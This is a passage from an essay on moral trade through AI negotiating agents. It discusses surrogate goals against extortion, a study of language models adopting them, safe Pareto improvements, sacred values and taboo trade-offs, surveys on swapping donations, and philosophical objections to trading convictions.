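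The surrogate has to be about as attractive to threaten as the original. If it is less attractive, Alice will go on threatening animals, and if it is more attractive, Bob will face more extortion than before. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that Bob may not know enough to get this right. For example, Alice might own a farm where she could hurt animals at almost no cost. Bob could have his agent care even more about burned money, but that would weaken his bargaining position.

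Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about stopping people from burning money. People judge what others value largely by what they do, and Bob has donated to animal charities for years but has never tried to stop anyone burning money. His agent would be more convincing if it spent some of his money on preventing this, but that would be wasteful. Baumann suggests that AI systems might avoid this problem if outsiders could inspect their goals.

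Surrogate goals are also harder to use when many people share a cause. Baumann imagines someone whose whole family wants them to live. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, threatening the person's life may be more effective than threatening any one of the surrogates, because it puts pressure on the whole family at once. Ethical causes are usually shared in this way. Thousands of people care about the same animals as Bob, so they would have to agree on a common surrogate, and each might be tempted to choose a different one to avoid having to give in to threats meant for others.

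*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could adopt such a goal, using 101 scenarios written with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount. The aim was for each model to give in to both threats equally often.

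Telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. One prompt asked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, a second had the model rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and a third asked for a decision without mentioning surrogate goals. Extra training worked about as well but had more side effects. It changed the model's choices by about 9 percentage points when money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, compared with 1 to 5 points for the three-step method.

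The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and newer ones might need only a simple instruction. The experiment had no live threatener, so it didn't test whether someone like Alice would switch to burning money. A restaurant's reputation is also easier to replace with a sum of money than a moral conviction. Bob might find it offensive that his agent would give up his resources to save banknotes, even if he understood why.

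In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to. An agent that behaved like this could lose its principal's money to anyone who made a pointless threat, such as threatening to bake pineapple pizzas.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. These are changes to a conflict that leave every party at least as well off as it would have been without them, no matter how the original conflict would have turned out. The parties therefore don't need to agree on who would have won.

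In one example, two countries both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each sends a representative, who can demand the desert or give way. The representatives would normally bring armies, so if both demand the desert, there is a war. The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but bargain as if conflicting demands would still be as bad as war.

| What the representatives do | Result with armies | Result the representatives act on | Actual result without armies |
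|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists could use a similar arrangement, in which their agents would bargain just as hard but a failed negotiation would destroy nothing.

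The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also see the other's instructions and make its own depend on them. Otherwise, one country could secretly send its army and get 5, leaving the other with −5.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, object that it is hard to prove that a representative is acting on the altered numbers. They suggest that the two sides instead write down their moves, reveal them at the same time, and then do whatever they agreed in advance for that combination. Outsiders can check this afterwards without looking inside anyone's mind or code, but the sides still need a court, a reputation or some other way to hold each other to the result.

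*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, makes the method more widely useful by adding payments. In one of its games, two players each get −9 if neither backs down and 3 if both do. If only one backs down, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The new arrangement moves every result halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 4. The incentives keep the same structure, and nobody can end up worse off. The arrangement sometimes requires one player to pay the other 3 points.

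Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes and found that payments made safe improvements much more common. They assumed that the recipient of a payment gains everything the payer gives up, which moral traders can't count on.

None of these arrangements gets rid of extortion, because they are only guaranteed to be no worse than the conflict the parties already face. If Bob would have paid Alice before, he will still pay her. The parties may also prefer different safe improvements. In the simulations, payments tended to make choosing between them harder. If the parties can't agree on one, they are left with the original conflict.

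## Values people refuse to trade

A surrogate goal would have Bob's agent treat burning $100 as exactly as bad as an act of cruelty to animals. Many people would refuse to make that comparison, whatever the sum. Psychologists call a value sacred if the people who hold it will not exchange it for money or other ordinary goods. Sacred values don't have to be religious. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) gives racial equality and personal freedom as examples alongside faith in God.

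Sacred values are a problem for an agent that looks for exchange rates. Victoria can say how much of her income she would give in exchange for Paul changing his diet, but if asked how much money would get her to eat veal, she may have no answer and may resent the question.

### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Tetlock and colleagues classify trade-offs by whether each side is sacred or ordinary. Paying someone to clean a house is routine, because it exchanges one ordinary good for another. Selling a vote is taboo, because it exchanges something sacred for something ordinary. Choosing which of two dying children to save is tragic, because both lives are sacred.

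In one experiment, students from campus political groups judged five routine deals, such as paying a doctor, and nine taboo ones, such as buying body parts or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of moral outrage, the taboo deals averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. But the groups disagreed about what was taboo. Libertarians hardly minded any of the deals, socialists disliked even some of the routine ones, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers. The sample had only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, but the results still suggest that an agent can't rely on a standard list of things not for sale.

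In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who runs a hospital. In the taboo version, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, who is five, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose between two dying boys. Some people read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time.

| What Robert did | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
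|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chose between the two boys | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought worse of Robert for agonising over whether to spend the money to save Johnny, even when he went on to save him. They thought better of him for taking his time when he had to choose which of two boys to save.

Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, note that people find it both confusing and offensive to be asked what their children or friendships are worth in money. One explanation is that a good parent doesn't treat the question as open. If so, an agent could do harm merely by considering a taboo offer. Suppose a stranger's agent offers Victoria $5,000 to eat veal. If her own agent replied two days later that it had considered the offer and decided against it, she might be more embarrassed than grateful.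 Her agent should decline at once. When it asks Victoria about her prohibitions, it should ask what it must never negotiate over, not whether she would break one for $10,000.

Robert drew the least outrage when he quickly gave up $1 million for Johnny. People object much less to spending money on something sacred than to giving up something sacred for money. Victoria can therefore donate part of her income to spare animals without breaking any taboo of her own, as long as Paul doesn't regard eating meat as sacred.

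### When a better offer makes things worse

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people in the middle of a real dispute, whereas Robert's hospital was imaginary and most readers had nothing at stake in it. The respondents were 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

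All the respondents opposed the compromises in the survey, but some rejected any trade-off over the issue, no matter how much their people would gain. Ginges and colleagues call this group moral absolutists. 46 percent of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, and about four in five of the refugees were absolutists about the right to return to their former homes in Israel.

Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99 percent of the West Bank and take in no refugees. A second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third offered no money, but the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return. That concession had no material value, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out.

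Adding money to the deal made opponents who weren't absolutists object to it less, as an economist would expect. Absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Cash was apparently not the only offer that insulted them, because in some of the experiments the added benefit was a life free of war and terrorism.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among settlers, it cut the odds of strongly supporting violence by three quarters. It roughly halved the odds of intense anger among the students and of joy at news of a suicide attack among refugees. People who read about the concession were no more confident that the deal would work, so they don't seem to have reacted this way simply because they thought peace was more likely.

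These were reactions to hypothetical deals, and people who are furious at a proposal in a survey may accept it once their leaders have signed it. Symbolic concessions can also be very painful for the side that makes them. In one of the settler experiments, Palestinian recognition of the Jewish people's historic right to the land softened the settlers' reactions, but a very similar recognition angered the Palestinian students when it was the compromise asked of them.

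Much of the later support comes from the same researchers. In an article for Library of Social Science (2018), the anthropologist Scott Atran writes that material incentives also backfired in the group's work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of the group's research, adds that sanctions on Iran increased support for the nuclear programme, but only among some people, mostly rural and religious supporters of the government. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, another paper from the group, makes the weaker claim that incentives are "less effective" when sacred values are at stake. Even the weaker claim would be a good reason for an agent not to respond to a refusal by offering more.

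### Refusals that give way

Tetlock and colleagues point out that people don't always act on the values they declare, so some researchers have offered real money. *The price of your soul* describes an auction in which participants could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that contradicted a choice they had made, or refuse to sell. The most common responses were $1 and refusal, and the prices in between became rarer towards $100. If the people who refused had only wanted more money, prices would probably have clustered just under the limit. However, $100 is not much money, and some of them might have signed for $100,000.

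A negotiation exercise with 212 business students, reported in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009), gives more reason for doubt. In each pair, one student represented a logging company that had bought the right to cut down four groves, and the other represented a Native American tribe that considered the groves sacred. If they couldn't agree, they would go to court. Before negotiating, some pairs wrote a passionate statement of their principles, while others just wrote down their plans.

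When both sides expected to win in court, 21 percent of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4 percent of the others. When both sides expected to lose, every pair that had written about principles reached a deal. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that some values are "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people refuse to compromise on them only when they have a good alternative to a deal.

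The evidence for this is thin. The difference between 21 and 4 percent comes from about five failed negotiations against one. The students were also playing roles, and their scoring sheets gave each grove 800 points, the same as two new schools, so the groves were not sacred in Tetlock's sense. And a tribe that expects to lose in court might compromise precisely because its groves are sacred, since a deal could save two of them when a trial would probably save none.

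### Three ways to represent a refusal

An agent for the tribe could record its refusal as a forbidden act, a strict priority or a very high price. The exercise's own numbers show how much the choice matters. The company earns $1 million from each grove it cuts down and can offer the tribe up to four schools, which cost it $200,000 each. The tribe loses 800 points for each grove and gains 400 for each school. (The exercise also had a gentler method of logging, left out here.)

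If they go to court and the company wins, it cuts down all four groves and makes $2 million after legal fees. If the tribe wins, the company loses $2 million. The tribe pays legal costs worth 200 points either way. If each side has an even chance of winning, then on average the company breaks even and the tribe loses two groves.

| How the tribe's agent treats the groves | Groves it would agree to lose | Deals better than court for both sides |
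|---|---|---|
| It may never agree to any felling | None | 0 |
| Saving groves has strict priority over everything else | Up to two | 10 |
| Each grove is worth 10,000 points | Up to two | 10 |
| Each grove is worth 800 points | Three for at least two schools, or all four for four schools | 14 |

The ban on felling is a side constraint, a rule that forbids an act even when the act would bring better results. An agent can follow it without estimating anyone's chances in court. But the ban rules out every deal the company would prefer to a trial, so the case goes to court, where the tribe has an even chance of losing every grove. The tribe might still want its agent to follow the ban, because having a judge take its groves is different from signing them away.

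Under strict priority, the agent first minimises the number of groves the tribe can expect to lose, and considers schools and legal costs only to break ties. It would accept the loss of one or two groves, even for no schools at all, but no number of schools would make it accept the loss of a third. This seems a sensible way to protect the groves, except when the risks are very small. If building a school raised the chance of a forest fire by one in a billion, the agent would have to turn the school down, which few people want. Tenbrunsel and colleagues cite research by Baron and Leshner in which people found a genetically engineered wheat more acceptable when the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000 than when it was 1 in 10. An agent using strict priority would need a threshold below which it ignored risks.

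Setting the figure at 10,000 points avoids that problem and allows the same ten deals. To get a third grove, the company would have to build 25 schools for $5 million, more than it could earn from the trees. But a richer company, or one that could build schools more cheaply, could afford it, and a network of agents searching for deals is likely to find such a company.

None of these methods can reproduce what Ginges and colleagues found, because in all of them adding a school to a deal makes it better for the tribe or leaves it unchanged. An absolutist might accept losing one grove to save the other three, but reject the same deal if the company added two schools, because the schools would make it look like a sale. The agent would need a further rule about which things may not be combined in one deal.

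The form of a payment can matter even when nobody's deepest convictions are involved. The Program on Negotiation's *Is the Issue Really Sacred?* describes a cartoon in which a dinner guest hands the host $20 instead of a bottle of wine. The host could buy the same wine with the money, but most people would find the gesture rude.

### Misreading a refusal

Suppose the tribe gives its groves strict priority, but the company's agent takes "our land is not for sale" as an opening bid. The agent offers one school, then two, then four. Each offer looks more like a bribe than the last, and the tribe may become too angry to accept losing two groves, even though it would have agreed to that at the start.

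The mistake is worse if the tribe's own agent makes it. An agent that valued each grove at 800 points would give up all four for four schools, because it would score that deal 200 points higher than going to court. The tribe could dismiss the agent but couldn't get the groves back, and no compensation would make up for losing them.

The opposite mistake is to believe someone who only pretends that a value can't be traded. Suppose the tribe would trade at 800 points per grove but tells the company that nothing could buy a third grove. If the company believes this, the most it can make is $2 million, by felling two groves and providing no schools. It could have made $3.2 million by felling four groves and providing four schools, and the tribe would have liked that deal just as much. If the tribe exaggerates further and rules out any felling, the two sides end up in court and lose a deal that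 both would have preferred.

Falsely calling a value sacred can also bring a better deal, for instance by persuading the company to settle for one grove. If agents always deferred when someone called a value sacred, people would have a reason to call everything sacred, and sincere claims would be harder to believe.

An agent should probably treat its own principal's refusals as real until the principal says otherwise, because it can ask again later and a missed deal is usually easier to recover from than a betrayal. To test whether the other side's refusals are sincere, it could start by offering something symbolic. If a company publicly acknowledged that a tribe's land is sacred and the tribe responded by asking for more schools, its refusal to trade the land was probably a bargaining tactic. If the acknowledgement made the tribe more willing to talk, the refusal was more likely to be sincere.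 A negotiator could fake the second response, but would then get an acknowledgement instead of schools.

### How many people would redirect a donation

Many moral trades don't require anyone to give up something sacred. When Rebecca and Christopher send their gun campaign money to Oxfam, neither changes their mind about guns or does anything they think is wrong. Pelc's two surveys suggest that most Americans would accept a deal like this, at least in theory.

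In the first survey, 2,244 people each chose a neutral charity from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. If an imaginary opponent also redirected $100, 86.2 percent said they would give the charity $100 meant for party politics, and 73 percent said they would give it $100 meant for their side of the abortion debate.

Pelc then tried to make the deal less appealing in a second survey, held in the first four days of November 2024, just before the presidential election. It included 2,139 people, all Democrats or Republicans, and the money would go to public parks, which few people feel strongly about. About 83 percent still agreed.

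People with strong views were less willing to make moral trades in both surveys. They were also less sure that a trade would make the world better, rating that claim 6.48 out of 10 in the first survey, compared with 7.16 for people with weaker views.

The first survey also asked everyone, including those who had agreed, to choose their main reason for hesitating.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
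|---|---|---|
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Objections of principle (the top two rows) are more common for abortion, at 29 percent, than for party politics, at 18 percent. We would expect this if more people hold sacred values about abortion than about parties. On both issues, practical worries are more common than objections of principle.

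The evidence for some of Pelc's other results is weaker than the introduction suggests. The introduction says that liberals, and people who judge acts by their consequences, were significantly more open to moral trade. But the first survey found no link with left–right ideology and only weak evidence of one with moral reasoning, and the second found no link with moral reasoning. The effect of religion is better supported. In the second survey, atheists were more willing to trade than others, and among non-atheists, those who cared more about religion were less willing. In the first survey, the difference for atheists narrowly missed statistical significance.

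Pelc suspects that reading about vote trading in Congress made people less willing to swap donations because it reminded them that they were bargaining over their principles, much as Tetlock's theory would predict. In support of this, the effect showed up among people who reason mainly in terms of duties and not among those who reason mainly about consequences. But the second group was small, and its estimate was so imprecise that the true effect in that group could have been just as large. Another possible explanation is that respondents dislike how Congress works and don't want to behave like it.

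The $100 in both surveys was hypothetical, so the figures probably overstate how many people would go through with a deal. They are also weak evidence about harder bargains. Someone who would redirect a donation to a children's hospital may be appalled by a proposal to accept a new abortion law in return for spending on schools. The paper has apparently not been published in a journal yet, since Pelc's list of publications, which runs to 2025, doesn't include it. The abstract of a conference version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, still describes moral reasoning as a significant predictor.

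### Deals that remain possible

The easiest trades to save are those in which each side receives something it holds sacred and gives up something it does not. For example, the Jewish and Christian colleagues who swap shifts each work on a day that has no religious meaning for them. An agent can search for such trades without knowing how much each person values their holy day.

Exchanges of one sacred thing for another are harder, but people don't treat them as shameful. The tribe might give up one grove if the company guaranteed the other three forever. The reactions to Robert suggest that an agent should handle this kind of tragic trade-off in the opposite way from a taboo one, by taking its time, going back to its principal more than once, and being ready to show how seriously it considered the loss. Adding schools to the offer could make the trade-off taboo.

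Symbolic gestures may make other deals possible, including deals about ordinary things. In interviews that Ginges and colleagues quote, a Hamas spokesman said that negotiation over the right of return could begin once Israel apologised for 1948, and a retired Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel as a Jewish state. An AI agent could notice that an apology was worth more to the other side than any sum it could offer. But it would have to persuade its principal to apologise, because an apology from software would probably mean very little to the other side.

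The agents could also leave out the sacred issue and trade over everything else. Victoria can refuse to discuss veal and still make a deal about software. *Reframing Sacred Values* argues against the usual advice to leave sacred values until last or to try to bypass them by offering money. Its argument applies most to peace talks, which fail if the central dispute stays unresolved. A moral trade can succeed without settling the sacred issue, although people who feel insulted over one issue may not want to cooperate on another.

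What people hold sacred can also change. *What Sustains Wars* reports that when people felt socially excluded, they began to treat some merely important values as sacred. An agent that kept pressing someone to sell something they cared about might therefore lead them to refuse any price, even if they would have accepted a high one before.

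## Moral objections to trading

Some critics object to moral trade itself, even when both sides are willing and neither gives up anything sacred. A tribe that refuses to sell its own groves doesn't necessarily share this objection and could still approve of other people's moral trades.

### Paying a pacifist to stay at home

Elena, a pacifist, has protested outside an arms factory every Saturday for twelve years. The owner offers to give $50,000 a year to a charity that houses refugees if she stops. Elena cares about refugees and could never raise that much herself.

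Ord replies that people with moral side constraints can trade without breaking them. They can refuse any deal that requires an act their morality forbids, and none of Ord's own examples involves such an act. Elena's constraint is presumably that she must not kill or help anyone else to kill. Staying at home on Saturdays does neither, so she may accept the trade.

Slightly different terms would fail this test. If Elena had to sign a statement that the factory's weapons never reach war zones, and she believed that they did, she would be lying. If the owner wanted her photograph for a sales brochure, she would be helping to sell weapons. Staying silent makes her less complicit than either of these would, especially if the factory would make the same weapons despite her protests. But the offer is some evidence that her protests work, since people seldom pay $50,000 a year to stop something that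 does them no harm. If the protests are reducing the factory's orders, Elena has to weigh the victims of the extra weapons against the refugees.

Even if the protests achieve nothing, many people would feel that Elena was giving up something important. Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, gives the best-known account of what that might be. In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological warfare but could get a job researching it. His family badly needs the money, and if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. In another, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim, a passing botanist, shoots one himself.

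Williams argues that utilitarians must think it obvious that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. He thinks they are wrong about George and probably right about Jim, though not obviously so. Some people have built their lives around a project, such as opposing a kind of weapon. Williams thinks that expecting them to drop it whenever other people's projects outweigh it attacks their integrity, because it treats them as a mere "channel" between everyone's projects and the best result.

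The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh notes that Williams was also addressing people who have no absolute rule against killing or assisting with such research. Ord's reply therefore doesn't fully answer Williams. Elena has no rule against staying at home. She refuses because opposing the arms trade is what she has been doing with her life.

Still, Williams was criticising a theory that tells people what they must do, and nobody is telling Elena that she must accept. His objection has more force if an agent accepts the deal for her. Suppose her agent values the protests at 20 points and the refugees' housing at 35, and so counts the deal as a gain of 15. On Williams's view, the agent was already mistaken when it treated the protests as something a higher score could outweigh. A list of things she must never do would not have prevented this mistake, so the agent also needs to know which projects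 only she can decide to give up, whatever the score.

Elena might accept, since campaigners often change tactics. Her agent could also look for a smaller deal. Perhaps the owner would pay $10,000 a year for her to protest without a megaphone.

### Rotten compromises

Some agreements are so bad that the parties should refuse them even if refusing means giving up peace. The philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, calls these rotten compromises. They set up or maintain a political order in which cruelty and humiliation are systematic and permanent. By humiliation, he means treating human beings as if they were not human. The victims are usually not parties to the agreement.

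Margalit's main test case is the United States Constitution, which allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand over slaves who had escaped from other states. For a delegate who disliked slavery but thought the Union would be a moral achievement, signing may well have been a moral trade, though the enslaved people had no say in it.

One defence of the delegates is that the Union would end slavery sooner than the alternatives. Margalit accepts this only if they had good reason to believe it at the time, and only if slavery could be expected to end within about a generation, because nobody may sacrifice the lives of one generation to benefit the next. The one exception is a compromise that prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. In the lectures, Margalit says the twenty years allowed for importing slaves pushed the one-generation test to its limit. Margalit (2009),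 in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, is blunter, comparing the recognition of slavery to a cockroach that ruins a whole bowl of soup.

Margalit thinks that rotten compromises are a tiny fraction of political compromises and that most of the rest are good. Private trades about diets and donations would rarely be rotten. But an agent that checked only whether both principals gained would have approved the compromise over slavery, so agents also need to consider who else a trade affects.

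An agent may also need to know whom it is dealing with. Margalit considers the Munich Agreement of 1938 rotten mainly because Britain and France made it with Hitler. He thinks a democratic German government could have made much the same demand without the agreement being rotten. Agents that used privacy tools to trade with anonymous strangers might protect their principals' secrets but unknowingly deal with someone their principals would have refused to deal with.

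Victoria would find Margalit's test too narrow, because it rests on the idea that morality is about our shared humanity. A deal that put millions of hens in cages could not be rotten by that test, however cruel it was.

### Doing good for payment

Suppose Victoria pays a stranger $20 a month to stop eating meat. Many people who think of morality in terms of duty would say the stranger's abstinence has no moral worth, because the stranger is only doing it for the money.

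Ord replies that Victoria's persuading the stranger may have moral worth even if the stranger's own act has none. He adds that it would be odd for a theory to imply that a world in which the stranger stops harming animals is in no way better. Finally, he points out that societies routinely give people selfish reasons to behave well, for instance by threatening murderers with prison. This last reply seems the most convincing, since few people think laws against murder are pointless because people deterred only by fear of prison deserve no moral credit.

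Ord concedes that some people have less reason to trade than others. A vegetarian may think that avoiding meat herself matters much more than getting others to avoid it. But if she avoids meat because she thinks it is wrong to make animals suffer, she presumably cares at least a little about the animals that other people eat.

Ord suggests that strict rules could sometimes encourage trade. Someone might think she must never lie, even to prevent suffering, but that she may get someone else to tell the lie. Many people with a strict rule against lying would consider this cheating, much as someone who hires a burglar is also guilty of a crime. An agent shouldn't assume that its principal would be happy to trade for anything she refuses to do herself.

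Virtue ethicists, who care above all about people's character, might doubt that paying a stranger to give up meat is as compassionate as giving it up oneself. Ord answers with Aristotle's view that we become just by doing what is just and brave by doing what is brave, even if we start for the wrong reasons. In the same way, a year without meat might make Paul more compassionate. He might, for instance, find it easier to think about how farms treat animals once he no longer had to defend eating meat himself.

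But Paul might instead get used to being good only when it benefits his causes. Ord gives no evidence about which habit Paul would form, and the answer probably depends on how visible the payment is. If Paul's agent reminded him every month what his diet had earned for the poor, he would be getting used to trading as much as to being good.

### Putting a price on convictions

In *What Money Can't Buy*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (1998) separates two objections to markets that people often confuse. The first is about coercion. For example, a peasant who sells a kidney to feed a starving family has not really chosen freely. The second is about corruption, the idea that buying and selling degrades certain goods. Fairer conditions would answer only the first objection, because if selling organs is degrading, it is degrading for the rich too.

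One of Sandel's cases is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which sold Disney the right to market its image for $2.5 million a year. A Toronto newspaper complained, "It's not the price that rankles. It's the sale." The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly argues that we should value different goods in different ways, and that markets treat them all as things to use. Someone who shares these worries might think Victoria lost something when she worked out that Paul's diet was worth at most 3 percent of her income to her.

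In *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015), Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski respond to people who object to markets because of what selling expresses. They argue that cultures decide what markets and money mean, so if a useful market seems disrespectful, we should change its meaning instead of rejecting the market. People already buy and sell pets and still love them. Jacob Sparks writes in *Can't Buy Me Love* that Brennan and Jaworski sold acknowledgements in one of their books to show how comfortable they were with markets.

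This is a good answer to mere embarrassment, since people who feel awkward about paying a neighbour to eat less meat may get over it. But some critics think that part of a sale's meaning doesn't depend on custom. Daniel Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that the symbolism of markets varies between cultures but argues that some sales involve the wrong attitude to the good being sold. Jonker describes a related view of Booth's, that anyone who accepts a market price for a good thereby accepts that it can be compared by price.

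Accepting $50,000 for the refugees would commit Elena to such a comparison in any culture. But it is hard to see why comparing causes should be degrading in itself, since everyone with limited time and money has to do it. Victoria was already comparing animals with the poor when she limited her giving to poverty charities to about $100 a year.

Sparks's own argument is that some things cannot be bought because they have to be a response to the right reasons. Nobody can admire you because you paid them to, though they can act as if they did. Similarly, Victoria can buy Paul's abstinence but not his compassion. Sparks adds that people who buy the substitute when they could have had the real thing show that they prefer the substitute. If Victoria could have changed Paul's mind by lending him a book, and paid him instead, she would seem to care more about his compliance than his agreement. If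 she had already tried and failed to persuade him, her offer would not show this. Agents might make it more common for people to pay when they could have persuaded, since a deal might take agents seconds and changing someone's mind can take years.

In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, the philosopher Debra Satz replies to Sandel that the idea of corruption is little help in deciding where to allow markets, except in a few cases such as friendship, where a sale destroys the thing sold. A conviction may be one of those cases, since a belief that someone will drop for money hardly counts as a conviction. But moral traders sell only their conduct. After a trade, Paul would still think that animals don't matter, and Elena would still be a pacifist.

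However, a trade can corrupt people's convictions in a more practical way, by giving them a reason not to change their minds. If Paul came to care about animals, he would stay vegetarian without a deal, and Victoria could stop donating. The poor would then lose 1 percent of her income, which is worth 8 points to Paul. He therefore has a reason to avoid films about factory farms, and the reason is respectable because he would be doing it for the poor. The problem gets worse as the terms improve for Paul. If Victoria were giving 1.625 percent, he would have 13 points to lose.

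Changing the symbolism of markets would not remove this incentive, but Victoria could weaken it by promising to keep donating for a few years if Paul ever came to share her view. She would probably consider this a small sacrifice, since she would much rather have a friend who agreed with her.

Ord suggests that traders could use a special currency that buys only moral services, which might reassure people who dislike exchanging sacred things for ordinary ones. The currency might make the trades feel less commercial, but Paul would still have just as much reason to avoid the films.

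### People and animals outside the deal

A trade union wants a new egg factory because it would create 200 jobs. An anti-poverty group opposes the factory over a local planning issue but agrees to drop its objection if the union campaigns for cheaper school meals. Each side gains 5 points by its own standards, and neither gives any weight to the hens, which will live in cages. Victoria, who was not consulted, rates the deal at minus 30 points.

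A trade has a negative moral externality when it makes things worse according to the moral views of people outside it. Ord accepts that such effects could outweigh the benefits of moral trade, but thinks this very unlikely if enough people of all views take part. Many trades also please outsiders, as Victoria and Paul's deal gives every other vegetarian who cares about animals reason to be glad.

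Wide participation would help. If Victoria's agent heard about the egg factory in time, it could offer the union something in return for barns instead of cages. But wide participation isn't enough, because the three legislators all traded votes and each swap between two of them still hurt the third, who wasn't part of it. Ord's condition therefore needs to be stronger. People who stand to lose from a deal must be able to join that deal, not just make other deals.

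Agents could make this easier by publishing proposed deals and allowing time for objections, though some people would then propose harmful deals just to be offered something to drop them. Publishing deals also wouldn't directly help the hens, young children or future generations. They can't trade, so they depend on people like Victoria noticing the deal, caring about it and having something to offer.

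Giving every outsider a veto would be worse. Suppose a married Hindu and Muslim couple agree to raise their children in both faiths, and some neighbours consider this a sin. By the neighbours' standards, the agreement is a moral externality, but few people would want a trading network to block it. Williams raises a similar problem for utilitarians. If most people in a society are so prejudiced that the presence of a harmless minority distresses them, adding up everyone's feelings could favour removing the minority. Williams argues that utilitarians would do better to give such feelings no weight.

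A network designed to protect outsiders would also have to decide which objections count. Even Brennan and Jaworski, who defend markets, consider it reasonable to regulate a market to protect third parties, according to the review of *Markets without Limits* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. But a rule that protected the hens and ignored the neighbours would itself rest on a moral position, and some of the network's users would disagree with it.

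### When both traders are mistaken

Moral realists believe that some moral views are correct whatever anyone thinks. If moral realism is true, a trade could satisfy both parties and still make the world worse.

Victoria and Paul's deal is fairly safe from this objection because a deal that is an improvement on two different moral views is more likely to be good than one that is an improvement on only one. If Victoria is right about animals, the deal spares them a lot of suffering. If Paul is right, it moves money to the poor and causes only a little inconvenience. The deal is bad only if both are wrong in some way that matters, for example because Victoria's money would have done more good somewhere neither has thought of.

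Ord replies more generally that people's moral views probably cluster around the correct one, even if nobody has it exactly right, so changes that improve the world by our standards will more often than not improve it in fact. If our views systematically favored changes for the worse, moral education and willpower would also do harm, so the problem would not be specific to trade.

This argument is convincing if people's mistakes are scattered, but less so if nearly everyone overlooks the same victims. Bargaining could then predictably make things worse, because negotiators look for concessions that both sides find easy to make, and the easiest ones often harm only those whom neither side considers. Suppose Victoria cares about birds and mammals but has never thought about fish. Her agent might find that Paul would happily replace chicken with anchovies in exchange for a donation of only 0.3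 percent. Both would consider this a good deal. But Paul may now eat dozens of anchovies for every chicken he gives up, which could make the trade harmful if fish can suffer.

Thousands of agents searching hard for concessions their principals would barely mind making would probably find many deals that harm things neither principal had mentioned. The agents could reduce the danger by counting such harm against a deal whenever the thing harmed might plausibly matter. Their principals could fairly object that nobody had asked the agents to make these moral judgments. Short deals are a less intrusive precaution, because they let people correct their mistakes at the next renewal.

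### More money, more morality

If Victoria earns $50,000 a year, 1 percent of her income is $500. A vegetarian who earns $5 million could make the same deal with a hundred people for the same share of income. The two may care about animals equally, but the richer one gets a hundred times as much of what both want.

The same applies to countries. In Pelc's example of the Amazon, Norway can pay to get its preferred outcome partly because it is richer than Brazil, so its payment doesn't show that Norwegians care more about the forest than Brazilians do.

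One reply is that money already buys moral influence. Rich people can fund charities, campaigns and think tanks without anyone's permission, whereas in a moral trade they have to offer the other side something it wants. Paul's causes gain from the deal but would gain nothing if a rich vegetarian spent the same money on advertising.

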